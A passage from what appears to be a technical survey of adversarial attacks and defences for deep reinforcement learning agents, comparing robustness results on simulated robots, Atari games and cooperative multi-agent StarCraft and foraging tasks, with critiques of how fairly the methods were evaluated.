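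SA-RL, the kind of attacker that ATLA trains against, does not rely on that assumption because it learns from whole episodes under attack. Against undefended PPO on HalfCheetah, RS reduced the return to 489, so the robot hardly moved forward, while SA-RL made it run backwards.

SA-RL is a weak attack when the observation is an image. In Pong, at a budget of 0.0002 (a twentieth of a grey level), SA-RL left a DQN agent with a score of 20 out of 21. PA-AD, which learns only the direction in which to push the agent's action, reduced the score to −21. On simulated robots, which attack is stronger depends on the task. Sun and colleagues report that PA-AD cut undefended PPO's return to 160 on Hopper, compared with 636 for SA-RL, but SA-RL lowered the return more on HalfCheetah.

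If a learning attacker fails to learn, the result looks the same as a successful defence. Experimenters therefore train many attackers with different settings against each agent and report the agent's lowest return. In 2021, Zhang and colleagues trained 30 value functions for RS and 100 to 200 SA-RL attackers per agent.

Even that may not be enough if all the attackers explore in the same way. In *Toward Evaluating Robustness of Reinforcement Learning with Adversarial Policy*, Zheng, Ma and colleagues (2023) gave their attacker, IMAP, an extra reward for exploring. One version is rewarded for reaching a wide range of states, and another for behaving differently from its earlier policies. On Walker2d, the WocaR agent had learned to lower its body, and SA-RL could neither slow it down nor make it fall, but IMAP made it lean forward and fall. Across four tasks, IMAP cut the performance of WocaR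 agents by 34% to 54%. Zheng and colleagues also found that an agent that withstood one version of IMAP could fail against another.

### The Hopper results of 2021

The table shows mean returns on Hopper at a budget of 0.075. Zhang and colleagues published all the columns except the last, which Sun and colleagues added for three of the agents. "Memory" means the agent has an LSTM.

| Agent | Clean | Random | MAD | RS | SA-RL | PA-AD |
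|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, no defence | 3167 | 2101 | 1410 | 794 | 636 | 160 |
| PPO with memory | 3060 | 2410 | 2397 | 811 | 784 | – |
| SA-PPO | 3705 | 2710 | 2652 | 1130 | 1076 | 856 |
| ATLA without memory | 2559 | 2153 | 1679 | 2329 | 976 | – |
| ATLA with memory | 3487 | 3474 | 3081 | 1567 | 1224 | – |
| ATLA with memory and regulariser | 3291 | 3165 | 2814 | 2244 | 1772 | 1232 |

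SA-PPO keeps 72% of its clean return under the gradient-based MAD attack and 29% under SA-RL. The ranking of the agents also depends on the attack. ATLA without memory has the highest return of all six agents under RS, but a lower return than SA-PPO under SA-RL.

The last two rows are the best evidence from this period for combining defences. Memory alone barely helps, ATLA with memory reaches 1224, and adding the regulariser raises that to 1772. This fits the idea that ATLA and the regulariser address different weaknesses. The combination also had the highest worst-case estimate on the other three robots, although on Walker2d it led ATLA with memory by only 20 points (3239 against 3219).

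PA-AD then lowered the combined agent's return on Hopper to 1232, and lowered SA-PPO's return on Ant from 2511 to −1296. PA-ATLA, which trains against PA-AD, kept a return of 2521 on Hopper against that attacker but only 1529 against SA-RL, so its estimated worst case is lower than the 2021 estimate for the ATLA combination.

Sun and colleagues ranked the defences by average return across five attacks. On Walker2d, SA-PPO ranks above the ATLA combination (3259 against 3178), although its lowest return is worse (1042 against 1224). Adding a weak attack to the list raises this kind of average.

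Zhang and colleagues tuned SA-PPO carefully for the time. They tried regularisation weights from 0.000001 to 1, trained 21 agents at each value, and kept the weight whose median agent had the highest worst-case estimate. At a weight of 1, clean return fell to 1436, and no weight brought SA-PPO up to the level of their ATLA agent. For every method, they reported the median of 21 agents rather than the best. But on Hopper they trained the ATLA agents for 5 million steps and SA-PPO for 2 million. They say longer training didn't make undefended PPO more robust to strong attacks, but that doesn't show whether it would have helped SA-PPO. The gap between SA-PPO and ATLA with memory is also small compared with the standard deviation across SA-PPO's episodes, which was 791.

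### Why the same penalty appears in three bounds

The regulariser had by then improved several other defences, and in September 2026 Andam and colleagues offered a theoretical reason. They treat the agent under the strongest attack as a second policy, π_wc. In state s, π_wc acts as π would act after seeing the false state. Let J be a policy's expected discounted return, so that the gap to limit is J(π) − J(π_wc). Let D be the average total variation distance between the two policies over the states that the agent visits when nobody attacks it. The paper proves an upper bound on the gap for each of three defences:

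- regulariser: gap ≤ [2R_max/(1 − γ)²] × D
- RADIAL: gap ≤ −[1/(1 − γ)] × E[A(s, a)] + [2γA_max/(1 − γ)²] × D, with a drawn from π_wc
- WocaR: gap ≤ −[1/(1 − γ)] × E[A_wc(s, a)] + [4R_max/(1 − γ)²] × D, with a drawn from π

A is the ordinary advantage and A_max its largest absolute value. A_wc is the advantage measured against the attacked agent's average action, with the attack continuing from the next step. In the bounds for RADIAL and WocaR, the first term is the objective the defence already optimises and the second is the regulariser's penalty.

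The average advantage of the attacked actions would give the gap exactly if it were taken over the states that the agent visits under attack, but the training data come from the agent without an attack. Under attack the agent drifts into other states, and it can drift further the more its actions change. The term with D allows for this drift. All three bounds follow from one theorem for comparing two policies, which Achiam and colleagues proved in 2017 and which contains a function that the user can choose. Setting this function to zero gives the first bound, setting it to the agent's ordinary value gives the second, and setting it to minus the agent's worst-case value gives the third.

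The allowance can be very large. Suppose that in every state the agent takes a good action (advantage 0.5) with probability 0.8 and a bad one (advantage −2) with probability 0.2, and that an attack changes these probabilities to 0.6 and 0.4. The average advantage under attack is then −0.5 and D is 0.2. At γ = 0.99, the first term of the RADIAL bound is 50 and the second is 7920. Constants this large don't help in choosing the penalty's weight, because the penalty would overwhelm everything else.

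The WocaR bound is weaker support than it looks. The average of A_wc, divided by 1 − γ, is exactly the gap itself, an identity that Andam and colleagues use in one of their proofs. Their bound therefore reads

gap ≤ −gap + [4R_max/(1 − γ)²] × D.

Adding the gap to both sides and halving gives the regulariser's bound again. The third bound is therefore correct but gives no separate reason to combine WocaR with the regulariser, so the case for combining them depends on the experiments.

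### Letting training set λ

Rather than keep λ fixed throughout a run, Andam and colleagues choose how large a gap to tolerate and let λ change during training. They call the approach RaC, for "robustness as a constraint". The tolerated gap is a fraction η of the agent's current return, Δ = η|J|, and after each batch of episodes

λ ← max(0, λ + ν(C − Δ)),

where ν is a step size and C is the upper bound on the gap, estimated from the batch. Suppose the discounted return is 300 and η is 0.2, so Δ is 60. If C is 100 and ν is 0.001, λ rises by 0.04. If C is 50, λ falls by 0.01.

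RaC-SA takes C from the regulariser's bound, and RaC-Radial takes it from RADIAL's bound. RaC-Mono is closer to WocaR. It instead requires that the worst-case return never fall from one update to the next, and raises λ when a lower bound on the change in that return is negative.

The practical version departs from the theory. It replaces R_max and A_max with the largest values in the current batch, and it scales the gradients of the return and the penalty to the same length before applying λ. It also omits a term for the change between successive policies, because PPO already limits that change. Andam and colleagues acknowledge that the constraint may not hold as a result.

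A bigger problem is that C is so loose. The discounted return can't exceed R_max/(1 − γ), so at γ = 0.99 and η = 0.2 the regulariser's C falls below Δ only if D is under 0.001. An attacker could then shift at most a tenth of a percentage point of action probability on average. If agents rarely reach that level, λ will climb to its upper limit and stay there. Andam and colleagues chose this limit by trying values from 0.05 to 1, so the method may often amount to a fixed, tuned weight. A plot of λ during training would show whether it stays at the limit.

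### The test with 2,328 attackers

Andam and colleagues tested eight methods on three robots at the usual budgets. Each method faced 2,328 attackers on each robot: 1,296 from PA-AD, 600 from SA-RL and 432 from RS. The ranges in their appendix give 776 combinations of settings, each with three random seeds. Earlier work had used between 30 and 216 attackers. Each sweep of 2,328 attackers took about 1,382 CPU-hours, and the whole evaluation took about 33,000, not counting the training of the agents or the tests used to select them.

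The table gives each agent's clean return, followed by the lowest return under any of the three kinds of attack.

| Method | HalfCheetah (0.15) | Hopper (0.075) | Walker2d (0.05) |
|---|---|---|---|
| WocaR alone | 5666 / −89 | 3317 / 596 | 6403 / 185 |
| WocaR + regulariser | 4786 / 4397 | 3147 / 1151 | 4800 / 4444 |
| RaC-Mono | 5335 / 4670 | 2782 / 1157 | 4434 / 1603 |
| RADIAL alone | 4054 / 4028 | 3487 / 859 | 3114 / 543 |
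| RADIAL + regulariser | 5272 / 4614 | 2877 / 1054 | 4588 / 3977 |
| RaC-Radial | 5903 / 3728 | 2617 / 1487 | 5585 / 4644 |
| Regulariser alone | 4903 / 3796 | 3555 / 1129 | 6129 / 401 |
| RaC-SA | 4983 / 4802 | 2276 / 1074 | 5763 / 3866 |

Adding the regulariser raised the lowest return of both RADIAL and WocaR on all three robots. WocaR alone collapsed on HalfCheetah and Walker2d, but with the regulariser it lost less than a tenth of its clean return on each. The regulariser alone also collapsed on Walker2d, where its return fell from 6129 to 401, and so did RADIAL alone. Combining the regulariser with either method kept the return there at about 4000 or more, so the benefit doesn't come from the regulariser alone.

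Constrained training gave the best worst-case estimate on all three robots, with RaC-SA best on HalfCheetah and RaC-Radial best on Hopper and Walker2d. It also did poorly under attack in several cases. On HalfCheetah, RaC-Radial scored lower than plain RADIAL (3728 against 4028) and much lower than RADIAL with a fixed regulariser (4614). On Hopper, RaC-SA scored slightly lower than the regulariser alone and also lost over a third of its clean return. On Walker2d, RaC-Mono scored 1603, against 4444 for WocaR with the regulariser.

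On Hopper, even the best agent lost 43% of its clean return, and the two regularised combinations were about as robust as the regulariser alone.

No single attack method found the lowest return for every agent. Across the 24 agents in the table, RS found it 13 times, SA-RL 8 times and PA-AD 3 times, although PA-AD supplied more than half of the attackers. RS is the oldest of the three methods and needed only an eighth of the computing time. But testing with RS alone would have put RaC-Radial's lowest return on HalfCheetah at 4681, almost 1000 higher than its return under SA-RL.

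The averages also leave out some failures. Andam and colleagues report the interquartile mean over 1,000 episodes, which drops the best and worst quarters, so an agent that falls over in a fifth of its episodes can score as if it never falls. On Walker2d under RS, RaC-Radial scores 4849 with a standard deviation of 2002 in its returns, while WocaR with the regulariser scores 4444 with a standard deviation of 842, so a plain mean might reverse their order.

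### How fair the 2026 comparison was

The comparison was fair in some respects. Every agent trained for 2 million steps with a network of the same size, every method had a search over settings, and every reported agent faced the same attacker settings. These conditions were more even than those in the 2021 comparisons.

The selection of agents is harder to judge. Andam and colleagues first picked agents from the search by clean return, then tested those against 40 RS attackers and discarded the weak ones. They ran the full evaluation on the rest, and the table shows the agent that did best under attack. They therefore used the same attackers in both choosing and scoring the agents, which makes all the scores somewhat too high.

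Selecting first by clean return may also have removed the most robust agents, because a large λ usually lowers clean return. This could help explain why the regulariser collapsed on Walker2d. Zhang and colleagues chose their SA-PPO agent there by its attacked return. Its clean return was 4487, which fell to 2908 under SA-RL and to 1042 when Sun and colleagues attacked it with PA-AD. The 2026 agent has a clean return of 6129, so its penalty probably had less effect. Its score of 401 shows that an agent trained with the regulariser can be fragile, but giving robustness more weight in the selection might have produced a much better agent.

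The tolerance η was set to 10%, 20% or 50%. For both RaC-SA and RaC-Radial on all three robots, the reported agent is the one with the η that gave the highest return against RS, and the best value differed between robots. With η fixed at 20%, which Andam and colleagues call the most consistent choice, RaC-SA scores 4435 against RS on HalfCheetah and drops from first place to behind RADIAL with the regulariser. A stricter tolerance did not reliably make agents more robust, and at 10% RaC-Radial scored only 888 in the same test.

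The loss also exceeded the tolerance in five of the six cases. On Walker2d, for example, RaC-SA had a tolerance of 10% and lost 33% of its return. The comparison is rough because these losses are in undiscounted return, while the constraint applies to discounted return. Still, it fits the suspicion that C rarely dropped below Δ.

WocaR alone lacks the regulariser that the 2022 method included, and its returns without an attack also differ. On HalfCheetah, WocaR alone scores 5666 without an attack and the version with the regulariser scores 4786, while the original WocaR agents scored 3993 in a later comparison by Belaire and colleagues. The fall to −89 is therefore evidence that WocaR depends on its regulariser.

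The evaluation also left out ATLA, PA-ATLA and undefended PPO, so it can't show whether a combined penalty beats training against an attacker. The scores from 2021 can't replace the missing results because those agents faced far fewer attackers.

### A cheaper estimate for games with few actions

Many groups cannot run a sweep of 1,382 CPU-hours. Oikarinen and colleagues' greedy worst-case reward needs no trained attacker and takes little more time to compute than playing an episode. At each step, the agent takes the worst action that the output bounds allow.

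An exact method would follow every sequence of actions that the bounds allow and record the lowest return, whereas the greedy method follows only one sequence. With two possible actions at each of 80 steps, the exact method would have to follow 2^80 sequences, about 10^24.

Oikarinen and colleagues compared the greedy estimate with the exact search on whether a Freeway agent gets its first point within 80 frames, a problem small enough to search exactly. At three of the five budgets they tried, the methods agreed on every episode. At the other two, they agreed on 37 of 40 episodes, and the greedy estimate was too optimistic in the remaining three.

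This error is the main weakness. The action with the lowest value now may lead to a state from which the agent can recover, while one with a slightly higher value leads to a state from which it cannot. The agent's own values also assume that the attack ends after the current step. Loose bounds cause the opposite error. The greedy score is therefore neither an upper nor a lower limit on the worst-case return.

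The greedy score is still a useful warning. In BankHeist, an undefended A3C agent kept a return of 1103 under PGD at 1/255, but its greedy score was 0.5. RADIAL-A3C had a lower return under PGD (975) but a greedy score of 852. When the two measures differ as much as they do for the undefended agent, the PGD result is very weak evidence of robustness, and a learned attacker is worth training. Computing the greedy score requires a finite list of actions, so it does not apply directly to Hopper or the other robot tasks.

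### When a rare success does more harm

Counting how often an attack changes the agent's action can also make a defence look better than it is. In *Regret-based Defense in Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, Belaire, Varakantham and colleagues (2024) argue that regularised agents are hard to fool but perform badly when an attack succeeds. Their defence limits regret, the difference between the value an agent would get if its observation were true and the value it gets under attack.

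Regret over all possible attackers is too hard to compute, so they add up a simpler quantity at each step:

δ(z) = R(z, a) − min R(s, a) + γE[δ(z′)],

where z is what the agent sees, z′ is its next observation, and the minimum covers every true state s within the budget of z. If braking late earns 1 when the car ahead is where it appears to be and −5 when it is slightly closer, that step adds 6. An agent that minimises δ leaves more room. The formula counts only immediate rewards, however, so it can miss a wrong turn that costs nothing until later.

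Belaire and colleagues tested their agents on a simulated highway against an adversary that attacks only at selected moments. Without an attack, every method scores about 22. RAD-DRN and RAD-PPO minimise δ using algorithms related to DQN and PPO, and RAD-CHT also trains against a set of generated attackers.

| Method | Attempted attacks | Attempts that changed the action | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
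| RADIAL | 6 | 5% | 4.2 |
| WocaR | 6 | 12% | 6.6 |
| RAD-DRN | 6 | 40% | 9.9 |
| RAD-PPO | 7 | 10% | 18.0 |
| RAD-CHT | 8 | 60% | 20.1 |

An attacker's success rate, meaning how often it changes the agent's action, is a poor substitute for the agent's return under attack. RADIAL has the lowest score even though the attacker rarely changed its action. The attacker changed RAD-CHT's action most often but barely lowered its score.

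RADIAL's loss is puzzlingly large, though. If the figures are averages per episode, 5% of six attempts is about one changed action every three episodes. Even if every changed action reduced that episode's score to zero, the average would still be about 15. The score of 4.2 may therefore cover only episodes in which an attack succeeded, in which case RADIAL's average over all episodes would be higher.

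Belaire and colleagues also report that random noise at a budget of 0.15 cuts PA-ATLA's return on HalfCheetah from 6289 to 3414, while WocaR's return does not fall. Sun and colleagues published the same clean return of 6289 but measured 6215 under random noise at the same nominal budget. The two groups must have used different agents or different noise, and until someone finds out which, the drop that Belaire and colleagues report is weak evidence against training with a learned attacker.

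### What equal tuning would take

Methods trained for the same number of steps can still be tuned unequally. If Andam and colleagues varied every setting separately, the ranges in their appendix give 72 combinations for the regulariser or RADIAL, 324 for WocaR and 432 for RaC-SA with its three tolerances. A larger search tends to find a higher best score even when the extra settings don't improve the method. If returns under attack vary by chance between candidates, following a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 500, the best of 72 candidates will score about 1200 above the average and the best of 432 about 1500. That difference of 300 is larger than several of the gaps between neighbouring methods in the results.

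Equal tuning effort means giving each method the same number of training runs. A grid with the same number of values per setting gives more runs to methods with more settings, such as combined defences with two penalty weights. An experimenter could instead draw 50 random sets of values from each method's ranges. The range for the penalty weight λ has to suit each penalty, since a weight of 0.1 means something different for a KL divergence than for RADIAL's loss. If the best value lies at the edge of its range, the experimenter should widen the range and count the extra runs towards the method's total. A method that sets λ automatically still needs its share of the runs to tune the step size, the upper limit and the tolerance. ATLA also trains an attacker, whose experience should count towards the training steps.

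Screening each candidate with 15 attackers from each of RS, SA-RL and PA-AD would take about 24 CPU-hours, at the average time per attacker in Andam and colleagues' sweep. Screening 50 candidates would take about 1,200 CPU-hours, which is less than one full sweep. Using all three methods matters because a search guided by RS alone would favour agents like RaC-Radial on HalfCheetah, which withstands RS much better than it withstands SA-RL.

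The final scores should come from newly trained attackers and, ideally, newly trained agents. After the search for a method's settings, the experimenter can train several more agents with different seeds and report the median, as Zhang and colleagues did.

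## What changes when a team is attacked

Hopper and the Atari games have only one agent to attack. In a cooperative task, the attacker can also choose which agents to deceive, and may be able to alter the messages they send each other. The team's loss depends on how much one agent's mistake affects the others, which no single-agent test measures.

### What the attacker may change

Attacks on a trained team differ in what the attacker can change:

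- observations of one agent, several agents or all of them
- messages between agents, which leaves the receiver's own sensors intact, so it may notice a contradiction
- actions, for example by adding noise to a motor command after the agent has chosen it
- a whole team member, which the attacker takes over and controls for the rest of the game

Taking over an agent is at least as harmful as perturbing its observations, provided the attacker knows the same things about the game in both cases. An attacker who controls the agent can choose any action, whereas one who perturbs observations can only cause actions that the agent's policy would take after some permitted observation. The worst-case return with one agent taken over is therefore a lower bound on the worst-case return when an attacker perturbs that agent's observations, whatever the budget. This bound is informative for a team because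 the other agents may still succeed, but it would be of little use in Hopper, where the attacker would control everything. A smoother network in the victim does not help against a takeover, so any protection has to come from its teammates.

### Counting the budget

An l_∞ budget does not limit how many agents an attacker can target. In the StarCraft scenario 10m_vs_11m, ten Marines each receive an observation with 105 entries. If the attacker changes every entry by 0.05, the l_∞ size of the attack is 0.05 whether it targets one Marine or all ten. The l_2 size is 0.05 × √105, or about 0.51, for one Marine and 1.62 for ten. If the whole team shared an l_2 budget of 0.51, the attacker could change one Marine's entries by 0.05 each or all ten Marines' entries by 0.016 each.

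The number of victims can also mean either how many agents are attacked over a whole game or how many are attacked at each step. *On the Robustness of Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Lin, Dzeparoska and colleagues, 2020) fixes one victim in advance, on the grounds that an attacker may gain access to one machine in a network but not to all of them. *Robustness Testing for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Zhou and Liu, 2023) lets the attacker pick new victims at every step. With two victims per step in a team of eight, all eight may be attacked during a game, so this attacker needs access to every agent.

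The share of time steps attacked also matters. Deceiving two of eight agents in half of the steps affects 12.5% of all observations, and so does deceiving one agent in every step, but the two attacks can do very different damage. For attacks on messages, the number of messages changed matters too. Standen, Kim and Szabo (2026), in *Finding the Weakest Link*, describe an attack on the messages one victim receives by this number, the l_2 size of the change and how often the attacker strikes.

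### A small ε in StarCraft

StarCraft agents observe a unit's health as a fraction of its maximum, so a budget of 0.05 lets the attacker misreport the health of a unit with a maximum of 100 hit points by up to 5. This can reverse the order of two enemies whose health differs by less than 0.10. Teams often win by focus fire, in which all agents shoot at the weakest enemy until it dies. Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou (2025) point out in *Constrained Black-Box Attacks Against Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* that an attacker can disrupt this by making different agents see different enemies as the weakest. The agents then divide their fire, even though each agent's choice may look reasonable on its own.

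A unit's type is encoded as a one-hot vector, with a 1 in the entry for its type and 0 elsewhere. A Stalker might be (1, 0) and a Zealot (0, 1). With an l_∞ budget of 0.05, the attacker can turn (1, 0) into (0.95, 0.05), which matches no unit type in the game. Changing one type into another takes an l_∞ budget of 1, or an l_2 budget of √2. The network may still react badly to 0.95 because it was trained only on 0s and 1s in these entries, but rounding them would remove the perturbation.

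This makes an attack on one-hot entries less realistic, much like changing an image by a quarter of a grey level. The reduced realism may not affect the results much, since Lin and colleagues noticed no major difference in their attack's performance when they perturbed only the continuous features.

### How small errors add up

Suppose an attack makes each agent err independently with probability 0.05, and the team succeeds only if every agent acts correctly. A team of n agents then succeeds with probability 0.95ⁿ, which is 0.95 for one agent, 0.77 for five and 0.60 for ten. For a team of ten to succeed 95% of the time, each agent's error probability can be at most about 0.005. A defence that looks good on one agent can therefore be far too weak for a team.

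This result depends on errors being independent and on the task needing every agent to act correctly. An attacker who coordinates the errors so that no two agents err at once reduces ten agents' success to 0.50. If all ten err at the same moments, success stays at 0.95. Adding agents makes a team more fragile when the task needs all of them, but more robust when some can fail. If only eight of the ten must act correctly, independent errors leave a success probability of 0.99, which is better than for a single agent.

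### When one agent's error makes its partner's action costly

The next example concerns two agents. A can give covering fire, and B can advance or stay back. The table shows the team's reward.

| | B advances | B stays back |
|---|---|---|
| A covers | 10 | 6 |
| A does not cover | −30 | 5 |

Without an attack, A should cover and B should advance. Suppose an attacker perturbs A's observation so that A fails to cover with probability q. The expected reward is then 10 − 40q if B advances and 6 − q if B stays back. Advancing is still better at q = 0.05 (8 against 5.95), but much worse at q = 0.2 (2 against 5.8). Once q exceeds about 0.10, B takes the wrong action by advancing as it learned to do, even though its own observation is correct.

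A smoothness penalty applied to each agent separately does not capture this. A's penalty depends on how much its action probabilities change, which is q in total variation whether or not B advances, although A's error loses the team 40 if B advances and only 1 if B stays back. B's penalty is zero when its choice is stable, so it does not encourage B to stay back. The penalty could still solve the problem by making q very small. But with the same regularisation weight for both agents, it discourages B from wrongly staying back, which loses 4, as strongly as it discourages A from failing to cover, which loses 40.

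The example is also a problem for QMIX, whose mixing network cannot exactly represent a table in which B's better action depends on what A does. Lin and colleagues raise a related problem for attackers. Training fits the team value assuming that every agent picks its best action, so the estimate is unreliable once one of them stops doing so.

### One deceived Stalker

Lin and colleagues believed their study was the first of attacks on cooperative reinforcement learning. They trained a QMIX team on the map 2s3z, where each side has two Stalkers and three Zealots, and attacked one of the team's Stalkers. A DQN attacker first learns which action by the victim would harm the team most, treating the four teammates as part of the environment. The attacker then perturbs the victim's observation until the victim chooses that action.

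To test the first step alone, they took direct control of the Stalker for 500 games per method.

| How the Stalker's action was chosen | Team reward | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| By its own policy | 20.00 | 99.8% |
| At random | 11.10 | 3.4% |
| Lowest value in QMIX's team estimate | 10.58 | 1.4% |
| Lowest value in the Stalker's own estimate | 10.52 | 1.0% |
| By an attacker trained to lower team reward | 9.39 | 0% |
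| Same, but avoiding actions that are hard to cause | 9.35 | 0% |

The abstract gives the clean win rate as 98.9%. Even when one agent merely acts at random, the team loses almost every game, so five agents facing five equal enemies apparently need all five to win. Win rate hardly separates the attackers here, and team reward, which also counts damage done to the enemy, is more informative.

The trained attacker made the Stalker hide until its team was nearly beaten and then walk towards the enemy to be killed. Attackers that picked the lowest-valued action at each step only made it hide, and it survived to the end of the game.

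In the second step, the attacker changes two features at a time, because changing only one often raises or lowers the value of every action together. It starts with small changes and tries larger ones if those fail. For this agent, the attack lowered team reward by 10.62, very close to the takeover limit of 10.65 set by direct control, and the team won no games.

An attack that only changes the victim's action does much less harm. With an ordinary one-step gradient attack, the team still won 28.7% of its games, more than when the Stalker acted at random. The effect of the target action also depends on the budget. With a fixed step size of 0.1, the team won 2% of its games when the attack aimed for the Stalker's own lowest-valued action, and 83% when it aimed for the trained attacker's choices. Those choices would do more harm if taken, but small perturbations often fail to make the Stalker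 take them.

The size of these perturbations is hard to compare with an l_∞ budget. They added up to 8.3 on average over 96 features between −1 and 1, which could mean 0.087 on every feature or 0.9 on about nine of them. This figure also measures how much the attack used, whereas ε limits how much an attack may use. The result shows that one deceived agent can lose the game for a QMIX team on this map, but it doesn't show the ε at which this begins.

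### QMIX and MAPPO under three kinds of attack

Guo, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Comprehensive Testing on the Robustness of Cooperative Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning*, tested QMIX and MAPPO on 2s3z and 11m, a battle between two groups of 11 Marines. Their state test is a one-step gradient attack on the agents' observations with an l_∞ budget of 0.05. Their action test turns one agent into a traitor, trained without access to the full state or its teammates' observations to make the team lose. Their reward test flips the sign of the largest 10% of rewards in each episode during training. The table shows win rates over 32 games.

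| Map | Algorithm | No attack | State | Action | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2s3z | QMIX | 96.9% | 9.4% | 0% | 0% |
| 2s3z | MAPPO | 100% | 65.6% | 0% | 0% |
| 11m | QMIX | 100% | 0% | 6.3% | 0% |
| 11m | MAPPO | 100% | 31.3% | 0% | 0% |

MAPPO withstands the state test much better than QMIX. With 32 games per entry, the standard error of the 65.6% is about 8 percentage points, so chance does not explain the gap. Guo and colleagues suspect that the training process causes it, since the two algorithms use the same network structure for the agents. The attack may also be more effective against QMIX, because one gradient step on a Q-value is a different attack from one step on a policy network's output. In either case, a defence built on MAPPO is not directly comparable with one built on QMIX, just as A3C and DQN agents were not directly comparable on Atari.

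The state test on QMIX also shows that good individual behaviour does not guarantee cooperation. In replays, the agents appeared to fight normally but did not work together, and they lost.

According to Guo and colleagues, ten trained Marines beat eleven enemies almost every time in the original version of the 11m map. With an eleventh Marine added as a traitor working against the team, they lost almost every time. Part of this drop may come from training, because the ten loyal Marines had learned to fight alongside ten others, not nine. A control in which the eleventh Marine stands still would separate the traitor's harm from the loss of a teammate.

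In the reward test, teams trained on flipped rewards mostly learned to run away, because damaging the enemy normally earns the largest rewards. A defence against observation attacks offers no protection from this. The reward test measures something different from the other columns, so its zeros do not belong in an average with them.

### Choosing the victims

In the covering-fire example, an error by A costs ten times as much as an error by B, so a test that picks its victim at random can miss most of the danger. Zhou and Liu built a test called RTCA that looks for the critical agents at each step:

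1. Watch the trained team play, with some random actions mixed in, and learn a team value for every combination of state and joint action.
2. At each step, search for the set of victims and the actions by them that give the lowest team value. The search keeps 400 candidate solutions and repeatedly recombines them.
3. Perturb the chosen victims' observations to push them towards those actions.

Learning the team value from play with random actions avoids the problem with QMIX's own estimate, because the data include mistakes. The table shows win rates for QMIX teams at an l_∞ budget of 0.1, on a map with eight Marines (8m) and one with three Stalkers and five Zealots (3s5z). Without an attack, the teams won 97% of their games on 8m and 90% on 3s5z.

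| Attack | 8m, one victim | 8m, two victims | 3s5z, one victim | 3s5z, two victims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise | 100% | 90% | 94% | 94% |
| One gradient step | 90% | 42% | 65% | 13% |
| PGD, 20 steps | 87% | 52% | 61% | 19% |
| Learned attacker, as in ATLA | 97% | 100% | 84% | 81% |
| PA-AD | 77% | 52% | 65% | 10% |
| RTCA | 84% | 29% | 32% | 0% |

Attacking a second agent usually does far more damage than attacking the first. On 8m, one gradient step lowers the team's win rate by 7 percentage points with one victim and 55 with two, which suggests that a team of eight Marines can make up for one confused teammate but not two. RTCA helps most with one victim on 3s5z, where the two types of unit have different roles. Each figure comes from 32 games, so differences of less than about 25 points may be due to chance.

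The learned attacker is hardly better than random noise, although attackers of this kind were among the strongest on simulated robots. Zhou and Liu attribute this to the size of the joint observation, which the attacker has to choose in full at every step. Their set-up also put it at a disadvantage, because they trained this attacker and PA-AD with every agent as a victim but tested them on one or two agents chosen at random at each step.

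PA-AD was the strongest attack when all eight agents on 3s5z were targets. It cut QMIX's team reward to 8.26, compared with 9.13 for RTCA, and the team won no games under either. Choosing which agents to target gives no advantage when all of them are attacked, so the strongest attack depends on how many agents the attacker may deceive, as well as on ε.

Standen and colleagues apply a similar idea to messages. They compute how strongly the attacker's loss changes with each message a victim receives, and use this to choose which messages to attack, which victim to target and when. They tested the method on agents that share their full observations and agents that learn what to send, in navigation, pursuit and traffic tasks. It had the largest impact in half of 30 scenarios, where it beat other attacks by an average of 42%. In some of the other scenarios, the attacked team did better than the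 unattacked one, which they take as a sign that the teams were not well trained. Attacking a poorly trained team is a weak test of a defence, because the team has so much room to improve by accident.

### Attackers who know very little

All the gradient attacks above use the victims' networks. Andam and colleagues asked how much harm an attacker can do without seeing the networks, the actions or the rewards. They tested 22 tasks with teams of 3 to 27 agents and observations of 15 to 351 entries. Ten tasks come from Level-Based Foraging (where agents collect food on a grid), six from a simulated robot warehouse, and six from StarCraft. The l_∞ budget applies to each agent separately.

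Their Misalign attack can read and alter observations. It rests on the idea that teammates who see the same situation have related observations.

1. Record the team's observations, 5,000 steps of them in most tests.
2. Train a network to predict each agent's observation from those of its teammates.
3. During the game, use PGD to find perturbations that make this prediction as wrong as possible.

The Hadamard attack, which cannot read any data, adds a pattern of +ε and −ε to each agent's observation. The patterns are orthogonal, meaning that multiplying any two entry by entry and adding the results gives zero. With four entries, for example, three agents could receive ε(+, +, +, +), ε(+, −, +, −) and ε(+, +, −, −). The aim is to push the agents' observations in unrelated directions.

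The comparison included a white-box attack, which uses the real policy to make each agent's best action less likely, and an imitation attack, which does the same with a copy learned from 5,000 steps of observations and actions. In the StarCraft tasks, Misalign beat the imitation attack at many budgets on every map but one. On 10m_vs_11m and one other map, it came very close to the white-box attack. The white-box attack may itself fall short of the worst case, because it works on each agent separately and ignores the team's reward. The imitation attack might also have been stronger with a copy learned from more data. In Level-Based Foraging, at least one of the two new attacks matched or beat imitation in 6 of 10 tasks. The Hadamard attack struggled to beat random noise on three of the six StarCraft maps.

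Andam and colleagues report return curves over a range of budgets. For Level-Based Foraging, they also measured how much longer the team took, which the table gives as the percentage increase in episode length under Misalign on an 8 by 8 grid with three agents. In the "all needed" tasks, the team can collect food only if all agents act on it at once.

| Task | 0.1 | 0.15 | 0.2 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
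|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full view | 6 | 21 | 52 | 76 | 193 | 286 |
| Full view, all needed | 11 | 30 | 104 | 189 | 227 | 227 |
| Sight of two squares | 5 | 19 | 32 | 44 | 72 | 72 |
| Sight of two squares, all needed | 10 | 44 | 139 | 152 | 171 | 171 |
| Sight of one square | 1 | 2 | 2 | 4 | 12 | 12 |

Tasks that need every agent are more fragile at moderate budgets, as we would expect from the calculation with independent errors. At budgets of 0.2 and 0.25, the increase is larger in the "all needed" version of all four matched pairs, including two pairs on a larger grid. At 0.75, the order of the two full-view tasks reverses. The values in several rows stop rising at 0.5, probably because every episode has reached its time limit, so the last column may reflect the limit more than the agents' behaviour.

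These budgets are much larger than the 0.05 used in StarCraft, but the observations are on a different scale. Each observation has 15 entries, which is consistent with three numbers for each of three agents and two pieces of food. If those numbers include positions in whole grid cells, as in the usual version of the game, a budget of 0.25 can shift each reported position by up to a quarter of a cell, and rounding to the nearest cell would undo the shift.

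Misalign worked against both MAPPO and QMIX teams. It hurt them almost equally in Level-Based Foraging, but in StarCraft it tended to hurt QMIX more at larger budgets, which is consistent with the 2022 state test.

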